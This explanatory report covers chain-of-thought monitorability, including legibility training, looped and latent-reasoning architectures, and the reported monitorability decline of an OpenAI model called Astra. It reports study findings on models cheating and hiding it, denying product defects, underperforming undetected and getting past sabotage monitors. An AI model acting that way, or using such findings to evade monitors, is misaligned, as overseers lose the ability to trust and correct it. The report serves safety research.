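Some researchers have rewarded models for clearer text and reported the tradeoffs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. A small "verifier" model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" model earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" model earns them for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Training repeats over several rounds, so the verifier has to learn from increasingly deceptive mistakes.

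The helpful model became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful model's solutions. But the helpful model was less accurate than a model trained only to get the answer right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

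Kim and Lee propose avoiding this cost by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve problems as accurately as possible, and the other rewrites its solutions to make them easy to check, without changing the answers. The developer has to train and run a second model but doesn't have to accept worse answers from the first. A rewritten solution can help someone check an answer, but it is less useful for finding out whether the first model considered cheating, because the original solution may never have included that thought.

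The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, had a simpler problem. Reinforcement learning led models to mix languages in their reasoning. The developers added a reward for keeping to one language and tested its effect on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the smaller model's language consistency stayed stable with the reward and steadily declined without it. The reward made little difference to performance on a mathematics benchmark but slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark.

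This is one of the cleanest measurements of a cost of readability, because the developers compared the same model with and without a single reward. But it covers only one small model and one aspect of readability. The reward trains the CoT directly, but it depends on which language the model uses, not on what the model admits, so it gives the model no obvious reason to hide a plan. An AI monitor that understands both languages may follow mixed text well, so the reward may mainly benefit human readers.

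### Training models to be monitorable

The method that Anwar and colleagues applied to GPT-OSS-120B rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's output. Its goal is to increase mutual information, which here means how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. The model writes several CoTs for the same question, each followed by an answer. Each CoT then earns

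reward = (1 ÷ n) × ln(P(answer, given its own CoT) ÷ average P(answer, given each CoT in the group))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose the model writes four CoTs, and one of them leads to the one-token answer "B". The model gives B a probability of 0.9 after that CoT and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, and 0.9 is three times that, so the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the model gave B a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward would be ln 1, or zero, because the choice of CoT would not affect the probability of B.

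The researchers wanted to improve the least informative CoTs, so they capped the reward at the level reached by the top quarter of each group. They could have rewarded the model whenever a monitor judged it correctly, but earlier attempts had produced limited and inconsistent gains. Such a reward also requires developers to know in advance which misbehaviour the monitor should look for.

The model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to write shorter CoTs had lost little monitorability. Another AI model rated its reasoning for completeness and clarity, and its average on the science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered more than half of that loss but gave up about a fifth of the token savings. On mathematics, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss and gave up 27.5 percent of the savings. Rewarding longer CoTs was competitive with the new method in this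 setting, so a developer might do nearly as well by letting the model write more.

Length explains little of the result in the programming experiment, where a small model had learned to cheat and hide the cheating. The table gives the main results, with the score calculated from the average rates.

| Version of the model | Cheats | Solves the task honestly | Cheating the monitor catches | Other runs the monitor wrongly flags | Score |
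|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Rewarded for longer CoTs | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Without the penalty on private codes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The last version has the highest monitorability score and cheats the least. But it honestly solves fewer than half as many tasks as the full method, and the monitor wrongly flags about five times as large a share of its runs without cheating. A company that chose between them by that score alone would lose a lot of performance without noticing.

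In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6 percent of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5 percent of the deceptive runs. After the new training, the model denied defects 24.5 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the deceptive runs. The denial rate was still far above the original model's, which was less than 1 percent.

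Developers are more likely to care about results from a model that nobody has damaged on purpose, so the researchers trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They tested how well a monitor could predict from part of the CoT whether the model's response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. The CoTs also became 11 percent shorter, which probably made the model cheaper to run.

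The results were less favourable when they applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B without first shortening its CoTs. They measured the share of its CoTs with a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. In the version that changed most, this share rose from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, which is within the margin of error, while the CoTs became about 62 percent longer. A company could pay considerably more for each answer with little improvement.

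The shortened model's test scores held up, but Anwar and colleagues haven't established whether the gains in monitorability survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. A company would need to know both, because it may keep training a model for months, and if the method works only at the end of training, the company would have to repeat it after each change.

Ordinary training sometimes improves monitorability on its own. In two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Developers can't rely on this, because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found only a weak and inconsistent link between monitorability and capability. That paper also excluded cases in which the intervention changed the model's behaviour less than 5 percent of the time, so its results don't cover rare influences that could still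 be serious.

### Why these costs don't carry over to other architectures

All these experiments compare one model that reasons in text with another, so their results would be the same even if a latent-reasoning design could do the same work with a third of the compute.

The experiments give a rough idea of how much monitorability a developer would lose. If a model wrote no CoT, a monitor without other tools would have to rely on actions and outputs. Baker and colleagues' weaker monitor worked this way and caught 60 percent of the cheating, compared with 95 percent for the monitor that could also read the CoT. That gap may understate the loss from a latent design, because the model in the experiment had no incentive to disguise its actions.

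Looped models still write text, so researchers can apply similar tests to them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by dividing the share of successful runs in which it detects the intervention by the smallest share the intervention must have caused. In the earlier example, the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 B answers, or 75 percent. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in 60 percent of all 80 B answers scores 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or 0.8.

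A monitor can get the maximum score of 1 by flagging every run. The same monitor would get zero on OpenAI's score, so a looped model's result on one can't be compared with an ordinary model's result on the other. Neither score measures the compute that looping saves or the capability it adds, and a company would need to know both to work out what it gives up by avoiding the design.

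## What models could gain by reasoning outside text

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning in text gives up any gains from latent reasoning, which takes place outside text. No company has published a measurement of those gains for a leading model. In experiments on small models, they ranged from nothing to a saving of about 40 percent in training compute. A group of AI safety researchers polled in 2025 expected far more, with a median guess that latent reasoning would eventually be ten times as efficient as reasoning in text.

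### The bandwidth argument

When a model writes a token, it picks one entry from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, the choice carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. The model makes that choice using the vector, or list of numbers, from its final layer, which can hold much more. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much. An ordinary transformer discards this vector after choosing the token.

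*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes work, because the model must either use tokens to describe what it has computed or recompute it at each new position. A model that passed the vector on could avoid both.

A vector might also keep several possibilities open at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. Vectors could also make intermediate steps easier to learn. In training, software works backwards from an error to find out how each earlier calculation should change. Sheffield and colleagues point out that in current models this process never passes back through a written token, because the choice of a token is all-or-nothing and can't be adjusted slightly. The process can pass back through a vector. They regard that as a danger because such training could give vectors meanings that no person would recognise.

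Some results suggest the gain could be large. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that "recursive reasoning models", close relatives of looped transformers, have done about as well on reasoning tasks as the leading models of their time, with far fewer parameters and far less training compute. Those comparisons don't cover the other tasks a general language model has to do.

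The ratio of 7,400 is a ceiling on how much more information could pass from one step to the next. It doesn't predict performance, because extra information helps only if the next step needs it. In the juggler problem, GPT-3 had to carry forward little more than the fact that there were 8 golf balls, and one token was enough for that. When one token isn't enough, a model can write more, and a hundred tokens carry up to 1,760 bits.

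Later steps can also use more than the token, because higher layers still have access to what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Passing vectors back would give the lower layers access to what the higher layers computed, too. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it wouldn't fundamentally lengthen the chain of steps a model can carry out over a whole answer, because an ordinary model also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes.

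### Feeding vectors back as input

Coconut (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model that was already five years old, to reason in vectors. It did worse than written reasoning on grade-school mathematics but better on a logic test that rewards comparing several routes, and it needed fewer steps. The model learned to reason this way only after its main training, from worked solutions. *Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts* (2025) applied the idea during pretraining, on general text. Its model feeds one vector back to itself before choosing each token, so the network runs twice per token.

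Wang and colleagues avoid the second run. Their model chooses a token as usual, then blends the token with the vector that produced it and uses the result as the next input. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation per token, and the model still produces ordinary text.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These matched or came close to ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. In the most favourable comparison, after further training to follow instructions, one 400-billion-token model beat an ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens on three of four mathematics and coding tests. It scored 73.1 percent on grade-school mathematics, against the ordinary model's 70.1. However, it had the advantage of processing each question twice before answering, and its pretraining used 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary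 run on the same text.

The models also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of it had moved into the vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction training and when the researchers showed the models examples of written reasoning.

In the newest version of the idea, *Attention Latent Feedback* (December 2026), Xiong, Chen and colleagues first tested which layer's output was most useful to feed back. The seventh block did best in a model with 8 blocks of layers, and the eighth did best in a model with 10. The final block's output may be too specialised in predicting the next word, which the model is about to receive anyway. The researchers therefore let every layer read the previous token's outputs from that layer and all deeper ones, and learn how much weight to give each.

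They used mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their layers into modules and use only a few for each token. In their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 47.0 percent. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the change helped as much as training on 1.38 times as many tokens. Both teams gave their models a very wide channel, and in their headline comparisons the gain was about what they would get from 40 to 50 percent more training text.

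### Running the same layers several times

A looped model gets more computation out of its layers by running them repeatedly. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of layers as often as the user chooses. With enough repeats, it can use as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. This often-cited comparison is about computation and doesn't mean that the small model performs as well as any model of that size.

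The Ouro models of 2025 are also looped. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports that the two projects reached about 3 billion parameters and trillion-token training runs, and that their models often matched much larger ordinary ones. But each loop adds to the compute needed for training, so comparing models by number of parameters overstates the advantage of looping.

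Schwethelm and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They trained 116 models that all performed 20 layers' worth of computation per token. The ordinary ones had 20 different layers, and the looped ones had fewer and reused some of them. The results fit a simple rule:

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × looped parameters

Here r is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if looped layers were as good as new ones, and 0 if repeating them were useless. With four loops, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so a block that runs four times is as useful as 1.9 different blocks but takes as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion, so the developer would have done better using that computation for extra layers.

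That result depends on the design. When the researchers widened the connections between loops, the exponent rose to 0.65, which makes the same block equivalent to about 2.5 blocks. The result also reflects how well a model predicts text in general, and looping helps more with reasoning than with knowledge.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) compares a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, both trained with the same amount of compute. With five loops, the smaller model matched the larger one on two reasoning benchmarks, averaging 36.5 percent against 36.4, but scored 27.0 against 39.8 on a trivia test. Its average over all 14 benchmarks was also lower, at 46.9 against 50.2. A model stores much of what it knows in its parameters, and looping doesn't add any. The looped model also needed 1.8 times as much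 computation to run.

Looping has diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues got the best predictions from a formula in which the benefit of looping approaches a fixed limit, which was higher for mixture-of-experts models. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested up to 32 loops in small models and up to 4 in models with a billion parameters. Moderate looping improved the models, but with more loops the gains levelled off or reversed, or training became unstable. Doubling the number of distinct layers gave better results than looping for about the same training compute.

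Ekbote and colleagues did find one case in which looping saved training compute. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, because a small model is cheap to run. Models that looped twice and trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given quality with less compute than ordinary models trained on 160. But the second loop adds compute every time someone uses the model, which cancels some of the benefit of keeping it small.

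The most heavily trained looped model with a published design is probably the one described in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), from a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. It has 3 billion parameters, excluding those for its vocabulary, and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. It beats ordinary models three or four times its size on a range of tasks that require software tools. Better training data contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The lab chose two passes through the layers because more passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

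The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls looping a tiny architectural tweak. Raschka says a model that runs its layers twice takes up no more storage but needs almost twice the computation. He also says a developer could move as much reasoning out of the text by making an ordinary model bigger. The evidence mostly supports this for the small numbers of loops that work well today.

The advantage may not grow with model size. The scaling exponent measures how quickly errors fall as models get larger. A design's lead grows with size if the design improves this exponent, and otherwise stays roughly constant. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, nobody has shown that extra depth of this kind improves the exponent.

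### Calculating how much reasoning each design can hide

Opaque serial depth makes it possible to compare these gains with the readability they cost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. They count only steps that have to wait for one another:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
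- In the second, each unit does four multiplications at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3, or 9. Most of a transformer's depth also comes from long sums. The hypothetical model from the first section has 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, and it processes a text of 131,072 tokens. By Sheffield and colleagues' method, each layer has three sums over 8,192 numbers, at 13 steps each. It also has one sum over 128 numbers (7 steps), one over 32,768 (15 steps) and one over all the tokens (17 steps), plus 8 other steps. The total is 39 + 7 + 15 + 17 + 8, or 86 steps per layer, and 5,160 for the whole model.

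In a looped model, the depth of the looped part is multiplied by the number of loops. If a 60-layer model runs only its middle 40 layers four times, it performs 20 + 160 layers' worth of steps, for a depth of 15,480. If it runs all 60 layers twice, its depth is 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Looping is therefore no worse for readability than adding layers, unless a developer uses it to go deeper than it otherwise would have. OpenAI's chief scientist made this kind of argument about Astra, which reportedly loops. Hashim quotes the claim that its depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

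Feeding vectors back increases depth much more. Wang and colleagues' model writes a token at every step, but it also passes the next step a vector that never becomes text. Its depth therefore grows with every token, as in a latent chain of thought, and reaches 1,000 times the ordinary figure over a 1,000-token answer. The developer would accept that increase in return for a benefit equivalent to training on perhaps 50% more text.

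For some designs, the depth figure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between steps is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can understand it.

### What holds the gain back

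An ordinary transformer can learn from every position in a text at once, because the text already exists and no layer needs a higher layer's output from an earlier token. Feedback removes this advantage, because each position needs the final vector from the one before. Training on a text of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 passes in a row instead of one.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this with an approximation. They run the whole text through the network as usual, shift the resulting vectors along by one position, and run the whole text again with the vectors added. Two or three passes work nearly as well as thousands. They use the extra passes only in the last quarter of pretraining, which limits the additional compute to 28 to 50 percent in their largest runs.

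Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem. When a model learns from an attempt that a slightly different version of itself produced, the software has to calculate how likely the current version would have been to write each token. An ordinary model can do this for the whole attempt in one pass, but a model with feedback first has to rebuild its vectors one token at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest two shortcuts but haven't yet used either to train a model.

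Instability is another obstacle, because a small error can grow each time a model takes its own output as input. When Wang and colleagues trained with only one and two passes, their model broke down once the feedback ran longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3 percent of the training fixed this, and in further tests the model stayed stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback. The researchers don't know exactly why three passes are enough, and other attempts to save compute failed.

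Looped models have a similar weakness. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the loss of a tiny three-layer model trained to loop twice. Loss is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Loss | Training speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no looping | 3.11 | 131,500 |
| Three layers, looped twice | 3.06 | 86,100 |
| The same looped model, run with four loops | 3.67 | – |
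| The same looped model, run with six loops | 4.97 | – |
| Six different layers | 2.95 | 88,900 |

Looping twice gave about a third of the improvement that three more layers would have given, and training was slightly slower. Running extra loops after training made the model worse than if it had never looped. Developers can reduce this problem by varying the number of loops during training, as the researchers did for the 3.5-billion-parameter model.

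Latent reasoning also gets less help from human writing. Pretraining text contains many examples of people working through problems in words, which a model that reasons in words can imitate. No similar collection of good reasoning in vectors exists, so even Coconut's training had to start from written solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models went back to longer reasoning after instruction training because the examples came from models that write out every step. A developer could instead let a model learn from its own attempts, but the problem with reinforcement learning would then matter more.

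Time and memory limit looping in particular. Each loop has to wait for the previous one, so two loops take about twice as long to produce a token. They can also take more memory. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) found that looping effectively doubles the peak memory the model needs to keep track of earlier text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing that memory between loops, but the model improved less, so they kept separate memory for each loop.

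Ekbote and colleagues have had more success reducing the delay from looping. In their design, each loop starts from what the previous loop produced for the previous token, so all the loops can run at the same time. An earlier version of this design lost much of the benefit of looping, but their version can outperform ordinary looping, though total computation stays high.

### The survey of AI safety researchers

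Delaney and colleagues asked what one of them called "a miscellaneous sample of more technical AI safety people" how much more efficient neuralese would be. They reported that "the median estimate of the median person was a 10x efficiency gain" at the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), with "huge variance". Each person apparently gave a central estimate, and half of those estimates were 10x or higher.

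The number deserves little weight as a measurement. The respondents weren't a random sample, and people who work on AI safety may know less about the practical difficulties of new architectures than the engineers who build them, though they may also have thought about the subject more because the prospect worries them. A tenfold gain in "efficiency" could refer to training or to running a model, which would give a company very different advantages. The respondents probably disagreed about when AGI will arrive, so they may have been imagining technology from different decades.

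The survey's respondents made their guesses before any of the 2026 experiments described here. Those experiments don't refute the guesses, which were about what latent reasoning might achieve after years of further work. Written reasoning also looked unimpressive in its early days, and it became far more valuable once companies spent heavily on reinforcement learning. But a company can't use the survey to work out what it would lose by keeping to text today. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the tax until a model without readable reasoning beats the best models that have it.

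### From small models to the frontier

To compare the experiments more easily, we can divide each design's benefit by the extra training compute it needs. A design saves training compute if the result is above 1 and wastes it if the result is below 1.

| Design | What it matches | Training compute | Net multiplier | Computation per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four loops (Schwethelm and colleagues) | An ordinary model 1.4 times its size | 1.7 times the ordinary model's | 0.6 | 1.7 times the ordinary model's |
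| Looped mixture of experts, reasoning only (Chen and colleagues) | An ordinary model about twice its size | The same | 1.0 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Feedback to every layer (Xiong and colleagues) | 1.38 times as much training text | About 1.25 times | 1.1 | 1.01 times |
| Feedback to the input (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5 to 2.5 times as much training text | 1.5 times | 1.0 to 1.7 | Less than 1.01 times |

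The highest figure comes from the comparison with the trillion-token model, which had a less favourable setup, so it is probably an overestimate. On this evidence, a company that avoids these designs gives up a training multiplier of at most about 1.7. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that is less than four months of progress. It is also well below the penalty of about 3 at which Delaney and colleagues tentatively expect neuralese to win out.

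The table leaves out any saving from shorter reasoning. If feedback let a model reach the same answer with half as many tokens, the answer would cost roughly half as much to produce, and a company might care more about that saving than about training. Wang and colleagues saw shorter reasoning in some conditions, but they call their evidence preliminary.

Small models could be a poor guide for several reasons, which papers in this field often acknowledge. *Parcae* (2026), which studies how to keep looped models stable, says that its results cover only small models and may not hold with large compute budgets. The review *Looped Transformers* (2026) does not rank the methods, because researchers have tested them in such different settings.

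The gain for frontier models could be larger than the table suggests. Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text or answers short questions, but leading models use much of their computation for long reasoning, where looping does relatively well. Many leading models are also mixtures of experts, and Chen and colleagues found that looping helps more in those models. The designs are new and improving quickly, and the companies with the best evidence have commercial reasons to keep it private. Astra's reported use of looping suggests that at least one company found it worthwhile.

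Additional depth could also help large models less, because they already have many layers and the later ones often contribute little. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained a pair of models with about 20 times the compute of their main experiments, the looped model was still behind by about as much as before.

The largest public test comes from WeChat AI, the research group of the Chinese messaging service. It gave models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters several positions to process each token, so that they did more unwritten computation before predicting the next one. Average scores rose by 0.99 points in the smaller model and 1.03 in the larger, with bigger gains on harder reasoning and knowledge tests. This is some evidence that extra hidden computation still helps at large scale, and that the benefit stays about the same as models grow. But this method doesn't send results from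 the top of the network back to the bottom, so the test doesn't show how much a large model would gain from doing so. A tenfold gain therefore remains possible, but it would have to come from designs or training methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

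## How readable reasoning declines without a deliberate trade

A developer's models can become harder to monitor even if it refuses to use latent reasoning and accepts whatever disadvantages that brings. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra reasons in text, but monitors can learn less from its text than from that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI researchers attribute this to the model's greater intelligence, not to its architecture or any direct training of the chain of thought (CoT). Other researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation.

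### The report that Astra loops

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. Many safety researchers were alarmed. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had helped write the paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that asked developers to consider monitorability before adopting a new architecture. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the change might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that limited use of recurrent depth would lead to extensive use.

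Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now saw only a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

If one pass through Astra's layers is half as deep as GPT-4, four loops would reach the limit Pachocki gave. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after the report, guesses that Astra uses three or four. Both the post and Raschka treat looping as no worse for monitoring than adding layers. Raschka also thinks The Information may have misunderstood the technique.

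Greenblatt replied that a looped model's depth may be adjustable after training, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed. OpenAI might be able to run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. Extra loops don't always help, as the tiny model in the previous section showed, and the largest published looped models use only a few. Greenblatt also wanted to know whether the design would make it natural to increase depth greatly in a later model.

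Even doubling a model's depth could noticeably increase the length of task it can do without a CoT. The post cites experiments on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. If that held generally, twice as many layers would multiply it by about 6. Looped layers are less useful than new ones. Under Schwethelm and colleagues' rule, running a block twice is worth about 1.4 different blocks, which would multiply the length by about 2.3. Neither number is an estimate for Astra, because the experiments had several confounding factors and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with the model it replaced.

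Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. By Roger's count, which is coarser than Sheffield and colleagues', one GPT-3 forward pass takes about 400 operations, so a similar model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity, who so far agreed that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

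### What the tests of Astra found

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable, and its CoT is less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, quoting the system card (the technical report released with Astra), that even monitors that saw everything, including the CoT, actions and outputs, did significantly worse than with Sol at most response lengths. On some tests, though, Astra remained almost perfectly monitorable.

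OpenAI also ran adversarial tests in which it pushed Astra to evade monitoring. Monitors failed to detect when Astra deliberately underperformed, and the model sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

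The biggest change was in CoT controllability. OpenAI had introduced a test of this in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from a standard benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction. Of the 13 models OpenAI tested in March, none scored above 15.4 percent. The CoTs often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

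Six months later, Astra controlled 60.9 percent of its CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The comparison uses CoTs of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. OpenAI had treated its models' inability to follow even simple instructions about their CoTs, such as writing in lowercase, as a reason to trust CoT monitoring. That reason is now much weaker, although following such an instruction doesn't show that a model can conceal a plan.

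The UK's AISI tested Astra's ability to work without a CoT before its release. It estimated that, about half the time, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person around 30 minutes. This length, called a time horizon, was far above that of any earlier GPT model. AISI cautioned that the estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. AISI also had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent.

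Outside researchers had trouble measuring the horizon for a different reason. They tested Astra without a CoT on 37 sets of tasks, and it scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to show where its ability ran out. After adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all, they put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Their earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. The raw scores depend on fewer assumptions, and on competition mathematics Astra solved 77 percent of the problems without a CoT, up from 39 percent for GPT-5.5.

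Lower monitorability also makes good alignment results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 90 to 45 percent, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved as before. Nothing suggests that the decline was that large on these tasks, and Astra also did better on behavioural alignment tests. But a week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

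### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and lead author of the 2025 paper on CoT monitorability, said at the time of the release that the decline came from a jump in intelligence. On this view, a more capable model can do more in each forward pass and has more control over everything it writes, including its reasoning. Korbak reported that controllability and no-CoT capability had risen together over several generations of OpenAI models, as one would expect if general capability caused both.

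If this explanation were complete, it would be the most worrying one, because no one could fix the problem by undoing a mistake. Critics doubted that it was. They thought Astra's no-CoT capability had risen more than the earlier trend would predict, and nobody seems to have forecast such a large drop in monitorability.

Architecture is the obvious alternative explanation, since recurrent depth would be expected to raise no-CoT capability. It's less clear why recurrent depth would help a model follow instructions about its CoT. OpenAI says looping had some effect but not a major one. Outsiders can't check this, but OpenAI could by training a smaller version of Astra with and without looping and comparing the two.

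The remaining possible cause is training that affects the CoT unintentionally. Developers usually have other AI models, called graders, score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that some graders could see the CoTs of recent models they were scoring. OpenAI concluded that the accident hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Some observers remain suspicious because Anthropic's models used to have much more control over their CoTs than OpenAI's did.

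Pressure can also be indirect. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on CoT monitoring. Two fit the intelligence explanation: models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even without reasoning. The third is that reasoning models now spend more time talking to people, working with other AIs and using tools, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed in with these interactions. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions during training, which blurs the line between graded output and ungraded reasoning.

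That third reason is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone was responsible, and it fits the finding, described earlier, that penalizing a model's answers can change its reasoning. The timing of the change is further evidence that training was involved. In March, OpenAI had found that controllability fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small open-weight model. Korbak said that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Something about the training, or about how a more capable model responds to it, must have changed.

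### OpenAI's November study

In November, OpenAI published a study of monitorability that bears on this dispute. Jeffrey Wang and four colleagues were its lead authors, and Pachocki was one of its advisers. As the first section described, the study linked better pretraining and some architectural changes to higher no-CoT capability, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data to higher controllability. All the explanations offered for Astra in September are therefore possible. Comparing Astra with Sol could not have distinguished between these explanations, because a single new model may combine better pretraining, a new architecture and different training data.

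The finding on reinforcement learning replaces the reassuring one from March, though the two are consistent if the effect depends on the model and the kind of task. The small model in the March experiment trained only on mathematics, where a correct answer earns the reward and no one gives instructions about style. A model that trains on varied work with people and tools has many more chances to learn to adjust its writing to what someone wants. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment.

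When both measures were low, a model with a complicated plan had little choice but to write it down in plain language. As they rise, monitors depend more on the model's tendency to reason openly. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, though, because a model may keep reasoning openly even when it doesn't have to, and high controllability does no harm if the model never has a reason to use it.

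### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

The study's finding about pretraining matters most for the tax. Researchers measure the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token of a text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(each token, given the text before it))

Suppose a model predicts a text one token at a time and gives the four tokens that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the last two tokens a probability of 1/4 each would have a perplexity of about 2.8. The loss in the previous section's table is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means a lower perplexity.

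Models with lower perplexity probably do more unwritten reasoning, because writers leave out their working. A text might say that a train left at 9:40, took 2 hours and 35 minutes, and arrived at 12:15. To predict "12:15", a model has to do the sum in the forward pass, since it can't write notes during pretraining. Books, articles and computer programs are full of such gaps, and many are much harder to fill. A model that gets better at predicting what comes after them must be getting better at reasoning without writing.

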